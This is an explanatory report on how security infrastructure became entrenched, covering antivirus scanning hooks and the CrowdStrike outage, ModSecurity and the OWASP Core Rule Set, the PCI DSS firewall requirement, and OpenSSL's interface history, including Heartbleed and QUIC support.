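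Antivirus products still lacked a good way to inspect scripts that run only in memory until 2015, when Microsoft released Windows 10 with the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI). Programs that run scripts, such as PowerShell, use AMSI to send the text of each script to the installed antivirus product just before running it. Attackers often disguise a script by encoding it several times, but the program has usually undone much of the disguise by then, so the antivirus product receives something close to the real commands.

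According to Microsoft's documentation, an antivirus vendor registers its product as an AMSI provider by adding entries to the Windows registry. But AMSI covers only programs that call it. It also runs in the same process as the script, so an attacker who already controls that process can tamper with it.

| Official interface | What a security product can monitor | Available since |
|---|---|---|
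| File system filter | Files as programs open them | Before PatchGuard |
| Registry notifications | Changes to Windows settings | Windows XP |
| Windows Filtering Platform | Network messages | Windows Vista |
| Process callback and handle filter | New processes, and access to existing ones | Vista's first service pack |
| AMSI | Scripts just before they run | Windows 10 |

Each new interface supplemented the earlier ones, so a vendor could keep its file scanner and signatures and add a script scanner. This is probably the main reason the file hook never locked defenders into file scanning, although they sometimes waited years for the next interface.

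Losing a hook altogether is harder. The open-source scanner ClamAV relied on a Linux kernel module called Dazuko, whose development ended in 2011. Linux had just gained an official interface for the same purpose, fanotify, and according to ClamAV (2016), the team had a bare-bones scanner working on it by November 2011. A completely reworked version took another four years. The rest of the product survived because its signatures did not depend on the hook.

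### The CrowdStrike outage and the way out of the kernel

PatchGuard stopped vendors from altering the kernel, but they could still run their own drivers inside it. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million PCs (Cimpanu, 2026, *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*).

CrowdStrike later explained that the update was a data file of detection rules, not a new driver. One rule used a 21st input value, but the company's software supplied only 20. When the driver tried to read the missing value, it read memory past the end of the list. An ordinary program that does this usually crashes without taking down the rest of the system. The driver ran in the kernel, so all of Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again at every restart until someone repaired them by hand.

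The cause was closely related to what had made signature scanning convenient, which was that vendors could send new data to a fixed driver many times a day without the slow testing that a new driver gets. CrowdStrike also sent this file to its customers without a staged rollout, so a mistake it could have caught on a few hundred computers reached millions.

Two months later Microsoft began work on what it now calls the Windows endpoint security platform. It lets a security product run in user mode, where ordinary programs run and a crash normally affects only one program. The product is notified of activity in the file system, processes, the registry and the part of Windows that manages handles, and it can block unwanted activity. If one of its rules stops Windows from starting properly, recovery mechanisms are supposed to restore the system. In an early CRN interview, *Microsoft Windows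 Security, Resiliency Updates*, Microsoft's David Weston called the first version a minimum viable product, and vendors could choose whether to use it.

The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, so the move out of the kernel has barely begun. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) lists products from eight companies. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of the year. CrowdStrike and four others plan to follow in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's own Defender is due as a preview in the first quarter of 2027.

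Cimpanu expects the products to rely far less on kernel drivers but describes the transition as partial. CrowdStrike's plans sound more modest. Ionescu, now the company's chief technology innovation officer, says in Microsoft's announcement that the platform will "augment" its kernel-level protection.

Microsoft is also restricting what can run in the kernel. Help Net Security's *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* reports that Windows updates since that month have been switching on memory integrity on eligible computers. This feature allows only trusted code and drivers to run in the kernel. Security vendors' drivers can still run there if they qualify as trusted.

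The kernel has technical advantages that may partly explain why vendors stayed there so long. ClamAV's *On-Access Scanning* says that blocking files in the kernel gives stronger protection than a purely user-space program can. Until November 2026, Windows also offered no full substitute, so vendors who stayed were not turning down a better option. Lock-in may have contributed too, because rewriting a mature driver is expensive and a vendor that moved out alone would have risked weaker protection than its rivals offered. The role of lock-in will be easier to judge in a year or two, when the alternative has been available for a while and some vendors may still be keeping their drivers.

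### Why allowlisting stayed rare

Application allowlisting lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list, whereas antivirus blocks the programs on a list of known malware. A brand-new virus is on neither list, so only allowlisting would block it. That makes allowlisting the obvious candidate for a stronger defense that antivirus might have kept out of use. Official bodies have recommended it for years. The US standards agency NIST published a guide to it in 2015, and Australia's cybersecurity agency includes it among the eight basic measures it recommends to organizations.

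The scanning interface could support allowlisting. A driver that can suspend a request to open a file and compute the file's hash can look up that hash in a list of good programs as easily as in a list of bad ones. Antivirus companies built lists of good programs. Forde writes that malware came to vary so quickly that known-good software was arguably easier to track, and in the 2010s vendors put a lot of work into recognizing trusted files so that their scanners could skip them. Microsoft also built allowlisting into Windows, first in Windows XP and then, with a tool called AppLocker, in business editions of Windows 7 in 2009.

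Administrative work explains the low uptake much better. If a company's employees use 300 programs and each is updated once a month, somebody has to approve 3,600 new versions a year, and every late approval leaves someone unable to work. An antivirus vendor can sell one list of malware to everyone, because malware is unwelcome everywhere, but the list of approved programs differs at every company, so each has to maintain its own. NIST warns organizations in its guide that they will need dedicated staff for this.

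A company can reduce the work by approving everything that carries a certain publisher's digital signature, which proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Updates from that publisher then need no separate approval. But attackers have gotten malware signed too, and Forde notes that vendors had to start keeping lists of bad signatures as well as good ones.

Allowlisting stops new malicious files better than a file scanner does, but it misses many of the same attacks. Code that runs only in memory bypasses it, and so does the misuse of legitimate tools, because those tools are on the approved list.

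So allowlisting fails the second condition for lock-in, at least for the hook. Antivirus may still have discouraged its adoption indirectly, if managers who had already paid for one product saw little reason to add a second that would annoy their staff. A survey of organizations that tried allowlisting and gave it up would be the best way to find out how much each reason mattered.

### What Apple did instead

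The iPhone offers no scanning hook, so conventional antivirus products don't exist on it. Its operating system, iOS, normally runs only code that carries a signature it accepts, and Apple reviews apps before they enter its store. Each app runs in a sandbox, which confines it to its own files and whatever else the user or Apple has allowed. A security company's app is confined in the same way, so it can't open another app's files to scan them.

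This is essentially allowlisting for a whole platform, with Apple approving apps once for everybody. The work that deters individual companies becomes manageable when it serves hundreds of millions of people. Apple could also impose the rule with little disruption because almost no iPhone apps existed for it to break when the store opened in 2008, whereas Microsoft would have had to break decades of Windows programs. Switching costs therefore probably helped keep allowlisting off most PCs, but they came from the software people already had, and removing the antivirus hook would not have reduced them.

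The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two designs, because Apple also controls the hardware and people use phones differently from office computers. Apple's approach has also failed at times. In 2015 attackers distributed an altered copy of Apple's programming tools, and developers unknowingly used it to build apps containing malicious code, which passed Apple's review. Commercial spyware such as Pegasus has infected iPhones through flaws in iOS itself. Because outside defenders have no hook into iOS, people who suspect such an infection can't simply install a scanner, and investigators mostly have to work from backups and logs they can export from the phone.

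## Web application firewalls: a rule language and a mandate outlast the product

A web application firewall (WAF) is a filter placed in front of a website. It reads the requests that browsers send and the pages that go back, and it blocks whatever looks like an attack. The website's owner can install one without asking the maker of the operating system for access, or even telling the programmers who wrote the site. Several companies now sell "AI firewalls" for language models that use the same design.

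The best-known open-source WAF is ModSecurity. OWASP ModSecurity, the project that maintains it, said in 2024 that it secured tens of millions of domains. The product has changed owners three times, and a rewrite of it went badly. Its rule language has proved much more durable, as has the payment card industry's requirement for some kind of firewall.

### How ModSecurity scores a request

ModSecurity began as a module inside the Apache web server. It can also run on a separate machine that relays traffic to many servers. Feisty Duck, which publishes the ModSecurity handbook, describes five phases in the life of a request:

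1. The request's headers arrive. Rules can reject it here before the server spends any effort on the rest.
2. The body arrives, including anything the user typed into a form. Most of the detection happens here.
3. The application has answered, and the headers of its response are ready.
4. The body of the response is ready, so rules can stop a page that leaks data.
5. The exchange is over, and ModSecurity can only log it.

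ModSecurity normally holds the complete request in memory until the second phase ends, so a blocked request never reaches the application.

The three parts of a rule specify where the engine looks, what it looks for and what it does about a match. Most site owners write few rules of their own and rely on the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP).

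Each rule match in the Core Rule Set adds points to a request's score. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* gives the default points: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. After running all the request rules, the firewall blocks the request if the total is at least 5, so one critical match is enough, as is a warning plus a notice. Administrators also choose a "paranoia level" from 1 to 4. Higher levels switch on more rules, which catch more attacks and raise more false alarms.

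Suppose an online shop shows a product when the web address ends in `id=1`. To fetch the product, the application pastes that number into a query written in SQL, the language of most databases. An attacker changes the id to `1 OR 1=1--`. Because 1 always equals 1, the query now matches every product. The two dashes make the database ignore whatever follows them in the query. This is called SQL injection, and on a badly written login page the same trick can let someone in without a password.

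OWASP CRS's *A new rule to prevent SQL in JSON* (2023) shows what happens when this request reaches the project's test server at paranoia level 2:

| Rule | What it looks for | Runs from level | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 942100 | Input that a small SQL parser recognizes as an attack | 1 | 5 |
| 942130 | A true-or-false condition such as 1=1 | 2 | 10 |
| 942390 | Another SQL injection pattern | 2 | 15 |

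The total is three times the threshold. At the default level only the first rule would run, and its 5 points would still block the request.

The same rules can give quite different protection elsewhere. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60 for the OWASP rules, with 40 as the default. A request with 15 points gets through at any of these settings. OWASP CRS calls this an improper implementation that will let attacks through. Cloudflare also runs its own rules, so its customers aren't necessarily less safe. But a buyer who sees "OWASP rules" on two products can't assume they block the same things.

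### Harmless requests that look like attacks

A developer found that the Core Rule Set blocked the text `yes, bob's`. According to Lightrun's *Rule 942200 triggers a substantial number of false positives*, a copy of the bug report, the apostrophe and the surrounding text triggered one SQL injection rule. The developer then ran the rule's patterns on a million sentences from Wikipedia, and 28,342 sentences matched, nearly 3%. A maintainer replied that the SQL injection rules were "a mess" and that the team was cleaning them up.

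Rule 942100, which caught the attack above, also rejected a login under the name "дор" in an old version, as Lightrun's *SQLi id942100 false positive on combination of two chars* shows. The log contains "4>@" in place of the name. Apparently the firewall had kept only the last byte of each Cyrillic letter's code, and the SQL parser flagged the result. Rule 942130 runs only at level 2 and above, partly because OWASP developers had seen it match ordinary sentences.

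Better rules can fix some of these errors, but others occur because the firewall sits outside the application. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a blogger who submits the heading `<h1>Welcome To My Blog</h1>` to WordPress. At level 2, the HTML tag matches a critical rule against cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in a page so that other visitors' browsers run it. The request gets 5 points, and the firewall may block it. The heading is harmless because WordPress has its own well-studied list of permitted tags, but the firewall inspects only the request and has no access to that list.

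An administrator can exempt that field from that rule, and the Core Rule Set includes ready-made exemptions for WordPress and other common applications. Each exemption records a fact about the application that someone has added to the firewall by hand. Rapid7, a security company, argues that deep protection would require the firewall to model the application's internal state correctly, and that the model would need adjusting whenever developers added a feature.

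Missed attacks have the same cause. In December 2022 the research group Team82 published a way to get past several firewalls by using SQL's functions for JSON, a common data format. The Core Rule Set blocked the example at level 2 but not at the default level. Its developers merged a new rule six days later, and no website had to change its own code. But the rule detects an already published trick, much as an antivirus signature detects a known virus.

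### How the rules outlived the engine's owners

Ivan Ristić started ModSecurity as a hobby and released the first version in November 2002. Apache 1.3 had no official interface for intercepting the body of a request, so he had to find a workaround, much as antivirus vendors did with the Windows kernel. Apache 2 added a proper interface, but it was undocumented.

In 2006 Ristić sold the business to Breach Security. ModSecurity had about 10,000 deployments at the time, according to The Register (2006). Breach kept the software open source and hired a team for it. But Ristić (2010) writes in *The state of ModSecurity in March 2010 (Part 1)* that Breach's business interests did not match the project's, and that the team spent more and more time on other work. Ristić left, and in 2010 another security company, Trustwave, bought Breach.

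Trustwave's most consequential decision was probably to move ModSecurity from the GPL to the Apache license in 2011. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code, while the Apache license allows companies to put the code in closed products. The Core Rule Set's license changed in the same way. Feisty Duck writes that commercial firewalls then began to include the engine and ship the OWASP rules by default.

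The ModSecurity engine aged badly. Version 2 depended so heavily on Apache's internals that it was hard to move to other servers. Version 3 was rewritten to fix this and released in December 2017, but four years later it still failed some of the Core Rule Set's tests. In OWASP CRS's *Talking about ModSecurity and the new Coraza WAF* (2021), project leaders Walter Hop and Christian Folini estimated that repairing both versions would take about 4,000 hours. Trustwave had stopped selling support that August and planned to end it in July 2024. OWASP took over the engine on January 25, 2024. That March, F5 NGINX, whose web server was the main one used with version 3, retired its ModSecurity module.

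Companies that used the rules were in less trouble than this suggests, because they could run them on another engine. Hop and Folini argued that the intelligence was in the rules and that the engine was replaceable. Their preferred replacement was Coraza, which Juan Pablo Tosso had written in Go. Coraza reads ModSecurity's rule language, and by 2021 it passed all of the Core Rule Set's tests. Several commercial products had also reimplemented the language. Microsoft Azure uses the Core Rule Set's severity levels and scoring in its own cloud firewall. When Trustwave announced the handover to OWASP, it promised to coordinate with Coraza so that both engines would keep the same language.

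The settings have been just as durable. *Migrating CRS 3 to 4* (2026) explains that version 4 of the rules reorganized how the firewall adds up points but kept the point values for each severity and the names of the threshold settings. Administrators therefore have little to relearn about scoring.

With a shared rule language, a company could leave ModSecurity and keep its rules, much as the adapter allowed in the earlier example of two toolkits. This is close to the opposite of lock-in to a product, but it was harder to escape the limits on what the firewall could inspect. Each rule starts by selecting something to inspect, such as the address, a header, a cookie or a form field. The language has no standard name for the SQL query that the application is about to run, because an engine in front of the application never receives it. A faster and safer engine that runs the same rules will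 still block `yes, bob's` wherever the old one did.

### How a payment standard came to require a firewall

Businesses that handle payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Requirement 6.6 was added in 2006, but it was only a recommended practice until June 30, 2008, according to SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS*. After that, companies had to protect their web applications by either having specialists review their custom code for common vulnerabilities or installing an application firewall.

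Ristić, who made a living from such firewalls, was uneasy about this. In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?* (2008), Ristić complained that most companies would buy a firewall because it was "the less ugly choice" next to a long and expensive code review. Ristić thought companies ought to do both, and that some would install the product and never really use it. This is a clear statement, from someone who stood to profit, that a security tool was spreading for reasons other than how well it protected. However, it was a prediction, and Ristić gave no figures.

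People were also confused about what the rule allowed. SC Media's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches* reports that people asked whether a firewall removed the need to write secure applications. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) stated that a firewall did not replace secure development, and that a well-run assessment could protect an application as well as a firewall or better, provided the company fixed the problems it found before the application went live. The council also accepted automated scanning tools as a form of assessment, which made the alternative to a firewall cheaper than the code review Ristić had in mind.

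Under version 4 of the standard, a company could still choose a review at least once a year to satisfy requirement 6.4.1 until March 31, 2025. Requirement 6.4.2 has since replaced it and accepts only an automated technical solution that continually detects and prevents attacks. The solution must be running and up to date, keep logs, and either block attacks or raise alerts that someone investigates immediately. These conditions address Ristić's worry about firewalls that nobody uses. OWASP CRS's *How CRS contributes to PCI DSS compliance* (2025) presents the rule set as designed for this role.

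The new requirement in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) also requires the solution to be "installed in front of" the application. In its guidance on the old requirement, the council gave a firewall and runtime self-protection, which works inside the application, as examples of an acceptable automated solution. In its guidance on the new one, it mentions only the firewall. The standard lets a company propose a different control if it can convince an assessor that the control achieves the stated objective, so self-protection isn't forbidden. But a company that wants to pass an audit with little argument will buy a firewall.

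The standard's other requirements limit the harm done by its firewall mandate. Under Requirement 6.2.4, developers must use techniques that prevent injection in the code itself, so a firewall alone doesn't satisfy an auditor. Requirement 6.4.3 covers the scripts on payment pages, and the council lists several ways to meet it, including a browser feature called Content Security Policy.

### Defenses that work from inside the application

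The most successful defense against SQL injection is the parameterized query. The application sends the database a query with a placeholder, such as "find the product whose id is ?", and sends the user's input separately. The database has already parsed the query's structure, so it treats `1 OR 1=1--` as a value to look up and never runs any part of it as a command. The apostrophe in `bob's` causes no trouble either. Parameterized queries therefore avoid having to guess whether a piece of text is an attack, as a firewall must.

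Programmers got parameterized queries through their database libraries. Java's standard library had them by 1997, five years before ModSecurity. PHP, the language behind a large share of small websites, got them later. Its original functions for the MySQL database didn't support them. Replacements that did came with PHP 5 in 2004 and 2005, and PHP 7 removed the old functions in 2015. Meanwhile, web frameworks such as Rails and Django began to write most queries for the programmer and to handle user input safely. With these frameworks, the safe way usually takes less typing than the dangerous one, which is probably why it spread widely. Programmers can still paste text into a query by hand, and parameters don't work for some parts of a query, such as the name of a table.

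Taint tracking is more general. The program marks data from outside as tainted, follows it as it gets copied and combined, and refuses to use it in a dangerous operation until code has checked it. Perl has offered a version of this for more than thirty years. In 2006 William Halfond, Alessandro Orso and Panagiotis Manolios built a tool that did the reverse, marking the text the programmer wrote and allowing SQL commands only from that text. In their tests it stopped every attack and raised no false alarms.

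Despite results like these, taint tracking in running web applications stayed rare. The language has to carry the marks through every operation on text, which slows the program, and a single library that loses them creates a gap. Ruby had taint tracking built in, but few people used it, and its developers deprecated it in 2019 and later removed it. Taint tracking has been more widely adopted in tools that examine source code before the program runs, where speed matters less.

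Runtime application self-protection (RASP) adds hooks to a running application, for instance where it sends a query to the database. The hook has both the user's request and the finished query, so it can check whether the user's input changed the query's structure. A firewall can't make this check because it doesn't have the finished query. But the vendor has to write a separate version of RASP for each programming language, and a bug in RASP can slow or crash the application it protects. Reliable adoption figures are hard to find, but RASP seems to be far less common than firewalls. Some of it now comes with other software. Datadog, a performance monitoring company whose code already ran inside its customers' applications, bought the RASP company Sqreen in 2021.

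Content Security Policy (CSP) relies on the browser instead. The site sends a list of the scripts a page may run, and the browser blocks any others, including those an attacker has planted. The major browsers have supported CSP since about 2013. Sending the list takes one extra header, which a firewall or proxy can add, so a lack of access to the application's code did not prevent sites from adopting CSP.

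Content Security Policy (CSP) has still protected few sites. For *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Lukas Weichselbaum and three colleagues at Google searched about 100 billion web pages and found policies on nearly 1.7 million hosts. On 99.34% of those hosts, the policy gave no protection against cross-site scripting. Many sites had allowed scripts written directly into the page, which is where an attacker would put one. Others had approved whole domains, and 14 of the 15 most often approved domains hosted something an attacker could use to bypass the policy. The Google team recommended attaching a random one-time code to each legitimate script instead of approving domains.

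*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth et al., 2020) tracked 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018 through archived copies and found that site owners struggled for years to restrict scripts with Content Security Policy (CSP). The usual obstacle is the site's own code. A typical older page has scripts throughout, some from advertisers who load further scripts, and a strict policy breaks the page until someone rewrites it. CSP is a useful comparison because it had a free and open integration point in every major browser and still mostly failed, since using it properly meant changing the application.

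### Did the firewall delay safer code?

Firewalls did not technically prevent sites from adopting parameterized queries, because the two work in different places and a site can switch to parameterized queries without changing its firewall. The timing doesn't suggest that firewalls delayed adoption much either, since frameworks were making safe queries routine in the same years that requirement 6.6 was driving firewall sales. OWASP's list of the most serious web application risks put injection first in 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025, even though the 2021 edition merged cross-site scripting into the category. A ranking is a crude measure, but this decline fits the view that firewalls coexisted with safe queries better than the view that they obstructed them.

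Delay within individual companies is more plausible. Feisty Duck recommends "virtual patching", in which an administrator writes a firewall rule to block a known hole without changing the application. It describes this as the use of ModSecurity that takes the least investment. Once the rule is in place, the repair is less urgent, and the old code may stay in use for years. That is reasonable when nobody has the source code or the people who understood it have left. In other cases, the firewall has probably let a company put off an easy repair.

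Someone could test this by comparing how long companies with and without firewalls take to repair the same kind of hole. The 2008 deadline would have been a good opportunity, since some companies chose a firewall and others chose a review, but no such comparison appears to exist. SQL injection is still a problem. In 2023 criminals used it to steal data from thousands of organizations through MOVEit, a file transfer product, and in 2024 US agencies were still urging software makers to use parameterized queries.

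The case that firewalls held back runtime self-protection is stronger. The two products do roughly the same job and compete for the same money, and since 2025 the payment standard has favored firewalls, which sit in front of the application. But self-protection was already uncommon before then, when the council still named it as an acceptable choice, so the new wording can't explain its slow start. It more likely started slowly because it needs a separate version for each programming language and can crash the application. The requirement may matter more from now on, because a company that wants self-protection will usually have to pay for a firewall as well.

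## TLS libraries: programs depend on the interface, even when the code behind it changes

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, including every HTTPS page. Most programs that use it rely on a TLS library, a ready-made set of functions, rather than their own implementation. The most widely used library is OpenSSL, an open-source project that started in 1998.

Suppose a shopping app has to send a card number to a payment company. The app calls an OpenSSL function to connect, and the library starts a handshake by listing the protocol versions and encryption methods it supports. The server picks from the list and sends a certificate to prove its identity. The library checks the certificate, and both sides compute shared keys. The app then passes the unencrypted card number to another function, which encrypts and sends it.

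The app's code depends on the names of these functions, the order of their inputs and the meaning of their results. Together these make up the library's API, or application programming interface. OpenSSL's developers can rewrite everything behind the API without breaking the app, but renaming a single function the app uses would break it. Many function names still begin with "SSL", the name of the protocol that TLS replaced in 1999. In the hourglass model, the API is the narrow middle, with thousands of programs above it.

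HAProxy, which makes software that distributes web traffic among servers, designed its encryption features around OpenSSL's API. HAProxy's *The State of SSL Stacks* (2025) explains that the company never moved to unrelated libraries such as GnuTLS, because their features did not justify the extensive rewriting required.

OpenSSL itself takes a long time to retire an interface. ENGINE, its plug-in interface for encryption hardware, appeared in September 2000, and a replacement arrived in September 2021 (OpenSSL, 2025). The project removed ENGINE in version 4.0, released in April 2026 (OpenSSL, 2026), but provided dummy definitions so that some old programs would still compile. Version 3.5 still includes ENGINE and will be supported until April 2030, almost 30 years after the interface came out.

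### Correct code behind a confusing interface

To check a certificate, a program must confirm that a trusted authority issued it and that it belongs to the site the program meant to reach. If the program skips the second check, an attacker who runs a Wi-Fi hotspot can present a valid certificate for some other site and read all the traffic. In 2012 OpenSSL did only the first check and left the second to each application.

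In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012) tested how non-browser software handled these checks. They found broken checks in Chase's Android banking app, in payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal, and in most payment modules for online shopping carts. The underlying TLS libraries were mostly correct. The checks usually failed because developers had misunderstood the libraries' options and return values.

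Amazon's payment library, for example, used curl, a data transfer tool that relies on OpenSSL or a similar library for encryption. Its developers tried to switch on the name check by setting an option to "true". But the option took the values 0, 1 and 2, and the safe value, 2, was already the default. Setting it to "true" changed it to 1, which disabled the check. PayPal's developers introduced the same bug while updating code that was already broken.

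Georgiev and colleagues called curl's interface "almost perversely bad". Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, replied on the project's mailing list and attributed the remark to this one option (Stenberg, 2012, *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*). Within a month, curl began to reject the value 1 and keep the safe default, so programs with this mistake became safe once they ran with the new version. OpenSSL added its own name check in 2015, but a program gets it only if its developers ask for it. An AI guardrail that returns a risk score and leaves the application to act on it would have the same weakness.

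### Heartbleed and the forks

OpenSSL's best-known failure was in the code behind the interface. TLS has an optional "heartbeat" feature, in which one side sends a short message and the other repeats it to show that the connection still works. The sender also states the message's length. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one, so an attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the server's private key. This bug, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL releases from March 2012 and became public on April 7, 2014.

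*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimated that 24–55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. The range is wide because many large sites fixed the bug before anyone could scan them. Netcraft's much larger survey (2014) found the heartbeat feature enabled on 17.5% of sites with encryption.

The fix added a single length check and changed no function that a program could call, so site owners could apply it just by installing the new library. All but five of the top 100 sites did so within 24 hours, though 3% of the HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Owners also needed to replace their keys and certificates, because attackers might have copied the private keys, and they did much worse at this. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10%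 replaced their certificates in the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

Heartbleed led to two forks of OpenSSL, which are independent versions that started from a copy of its code. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system created LibreSSL and removed a lot of old code. Google created BoringSSL for its own products. Neither fork replaced OpenSSL outside OpenBSD and Google.

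BoringSSL's functions change often, and Google doesn't maintain older versions for people who can't keep up. In *Support building ssl and hashlib modules against AWS-LC*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant recalls that the BoringSSL team had warned Python against depending on it. LibreSSL added a simpler, safer API called libtls, but programs need significant changes to use it. LibreSSL also kept an OpenSSL-style API, which gradually diverged from the original. Alpine Linux, a small Linux distribution, adopted LibreSSL in 2016 and returned to OpenSSL in 2019.

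OpenSSL also improved. Paul Kehrer and Alex Gaynor maintain Python's main cryptography library, which relies on OpenSSL. In *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography* (2026), they credit OpenSSL with introducing proper code review and automated testing after Heartbleed. So a company that stayed with OpenSSL in those years wasn't obviously stuck with an inferior library.

### Six years without a QUIC interface

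QUIC, a transport protocol that Google began developing in 2012, is a better candidate for lock-in. HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's basic protocol, runs on it. With older transport protocols, the TLS library encrypts the data. QUIC encrypts its own packets and uses the library only for the handshake, so it has to get the handshake messages and the resulting keys from the library. OpenSSL had no supported functions for this. BoringSSL added a few, and several independent QUIC libraries began to use them.

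In January 2019, Stenberg predicted on daniel.haxx.se, his blog, that the missing functions would slow QUIC down. He had seen something similar with HTTP/2 in 2015, which needed a TLS feature that the installed versions of OpenSSL often lacked. The dispute that followed took six years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | A contributor proposes adding BoringSSL's QUIC functions to OpenSSL |
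| February 2020 | OpenSSL postpones the decision until after version 3.0 |
| March 2021 | Microsoft and Akamai announce quictls, a copy of OpenSSL with the functions added |
| May 2021 | The internet's standards body publishes QUIC as a standard |
| September 2021 | OpenSSL releases version 3.0 |
| October 2021 | OpenSSL decides to write its own complete QUIC implementation and rejects the proposal |
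| 2023 | OpenSSL 3.2 includes the first part of that implementation, for clients |
| April 2025 | OpenSSL 3.5 adds functions for outside QUIC libraries |

OpenSSL (2020) gave a sensible reason for the postponement. QUIC was still changing, and because OpenSSL promises to keep its functions stable, it might have had to support a poor API "for a very long time". Its experience with ENGINE suggests this concern was realistic. But QUIC was a finished standard by the time OpenSSL rejected the proposal. daniel.haxx.se's *The QUIC API OpenSSL will not provide* (2021) points out that several good QUIC libraries already existed, and that OpenSSL's plan for its own version explicitly excluded an HTTP/3 API from the first release.

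Some developers found a way around the missing functions. OpenSSL has a debugging feature that reports a connection's keys so that engineers can decrypt recorded traffic. A developer of the NGINX web server used it to pass the keys to a QUIC library, and HAProxy adopted the method. It works only for servers, and it doesn't support the QUIC feature that lets returning visitors send data in their first message. Antivirus vendors had used a similar workaround when they patched the Windows kernel to get information that Microsoft didn't offer.

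Browsers and large hosting companies adopted QUIC anyway, so the delay mostly affected people who used the TLS library that came with their operating system. Another post on daniel.haxx.se explains why Linux distributions had trouble. Curl can't easily use one TLS library for QUIC and another for everything else, so a distribution that wanted HTTP/3 in curl had to replace OpenSSL throughout the program. Debian tried this with GnuTLS.

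OpenSSL's own QUIC implementation was a poor substitute. Stenberg (2025), in *OpenSSL QUIC is experimental*, reported that a rival library, ngtcp2, uploaded data two to four times as fast, and that OpenSSL's version used 25 times as much memory in some tests. Curl dropped support for OpenSSL's version in January 2026. According to *More HTTP/3 focus, one backend less* (daniel.haxx.se), it was still up to three times slower and lacked controls that curl's developers had been requesting since before its release. In a 2025 talk, *{QUIC,Hello} from OpenSSL*, OpenSSL developer Nedvedicky had already listed making the implementation more robust as a possible next step.

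The functions that OpenSSL (2025) added in version 3.5 solved the problem. They differ from BoringSSL's, and HAProxy expected that adapting existing QUIC libraries would take significant work. At least one library, ngtcp2, took less than six months to adapt. In October 2025, Stenberg (2025) noted in *Anyone likes OpenSSL-QUIC ?* that curl could now run ngtcp2 on ordinary OpenSSL.

The QUIC case meets the second and third conditions for lock-in better than anything in the antivirus or firewall histories. OpenSSL was the popular library, its interface excluded a specific, working improvement, and many users stayed because switching was difficult. But the obstacle was a decision by OpenSSL's maintainers. Someone had written the missing functions in 2019, and adding them would not have broken any existing program. Users had to wait for the maintainers, as antivirus vendors had to wait for Microsoft.

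### Leaving a slow library

OpenSSL 3.0 also replaced ENGINE with "providers", which let a running program swap in a different version of any algorithm. Because the list of algorithms can now change at any moment, the library has to lock it for every lookup. On a machine with many processor cores, the cores spend much of their time waiting for one another to release the lock.

HAProxy measured the effect in 2024 on a 64-core server and repeated its tests with its own, faster locks. A resumed connection reuses an earlier handshake, so it takes much less computation than a new connection, which needs a full handshake. AWS-LC is Amazon's fork of BoringSSL.

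| Library | New connections per second | Resumed, standard locks | Resumed, HAProxy's locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS-LC, best build | over 63,000 | 183,000 | 183,000 |
| OpenSSL 1.1.1 | 48,000 | 17,800 | 124,000 |
| OpenSSL 3.1 to 3.4 | 42,500 | 25,000 | 28,000 |
| OpenSSL 3.0.14 | 21,000 | 3,700 | 8,000 |

How OpenSSL 1.1.1 compares with the later 3.x versions depends on the locks used. With HAProxy's locks, version 1.1.1 handled more than four times as many resumed connections. With the standard locks, it did worse than versions 3.1 to 3.4 when using all 64 cores, but much better when using 32. Version 3.0 did badly in every test, but many Linux distributions adopted it because OpenSSL had promised it long-term support and was about to end support for 1.1.1.

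Kehrer and Gaynor found similar problems in Python. Loading one common type of key took five to eight times as long in an early OpenSSL 3.0 release as in 1.1.1, and later improvements reduced that to three times. Their own code for reading certificates was ten times as fast as OpenSSL 3's. They reject the usual explanation that OpenSSL lacks money, because it has more full-time engineers than BoringSSL or LibreSSL.

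People who know the library well disagree about how much of the slowdown remains. Ristić (2025), in *OpenSSL Performance Still Under Scrutiny*, considers version 3.5 finally comparable to 1.1.1. In *Awesome article, some return from the field*, a discussion on the news site LWN, a commenter called hkario (2026) put the difference at a few percent for programs that look up an algorithm once and reuse it. HAProxy's Willy Tarreau, posting as wtarreau (2026), replied that HAProxy's own traffic was still about 4.5 times slower. Both can be right, because the new design slows some ways of using the library much more than others. A developer whose old code uses it in one of the slow ways has to rewrite that code or find another library.

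AWS-LC is the easiest replacement for OpenSSL, since Amazon keeps their functions compatible. Amazon's engineers sent HAProxy the patches it needed, and HAProxy now offers ready-made packages built with AWS-LC. The patches worked much like the adapter in the example of two guardrail toolkits.

For people who use their operating system's copy of OpenSSL, the main drawback of switching to another library is the extra maintenance. HAProxy warns that they stop getting automatic security updates and have to watch for vulnerabilities themselves. Distributions want a library with years of guaranteed support, but AWS-LC has no general long-term support version. Debian 13, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and Ubuntu 26.04 all use OpenSSL 3.5.

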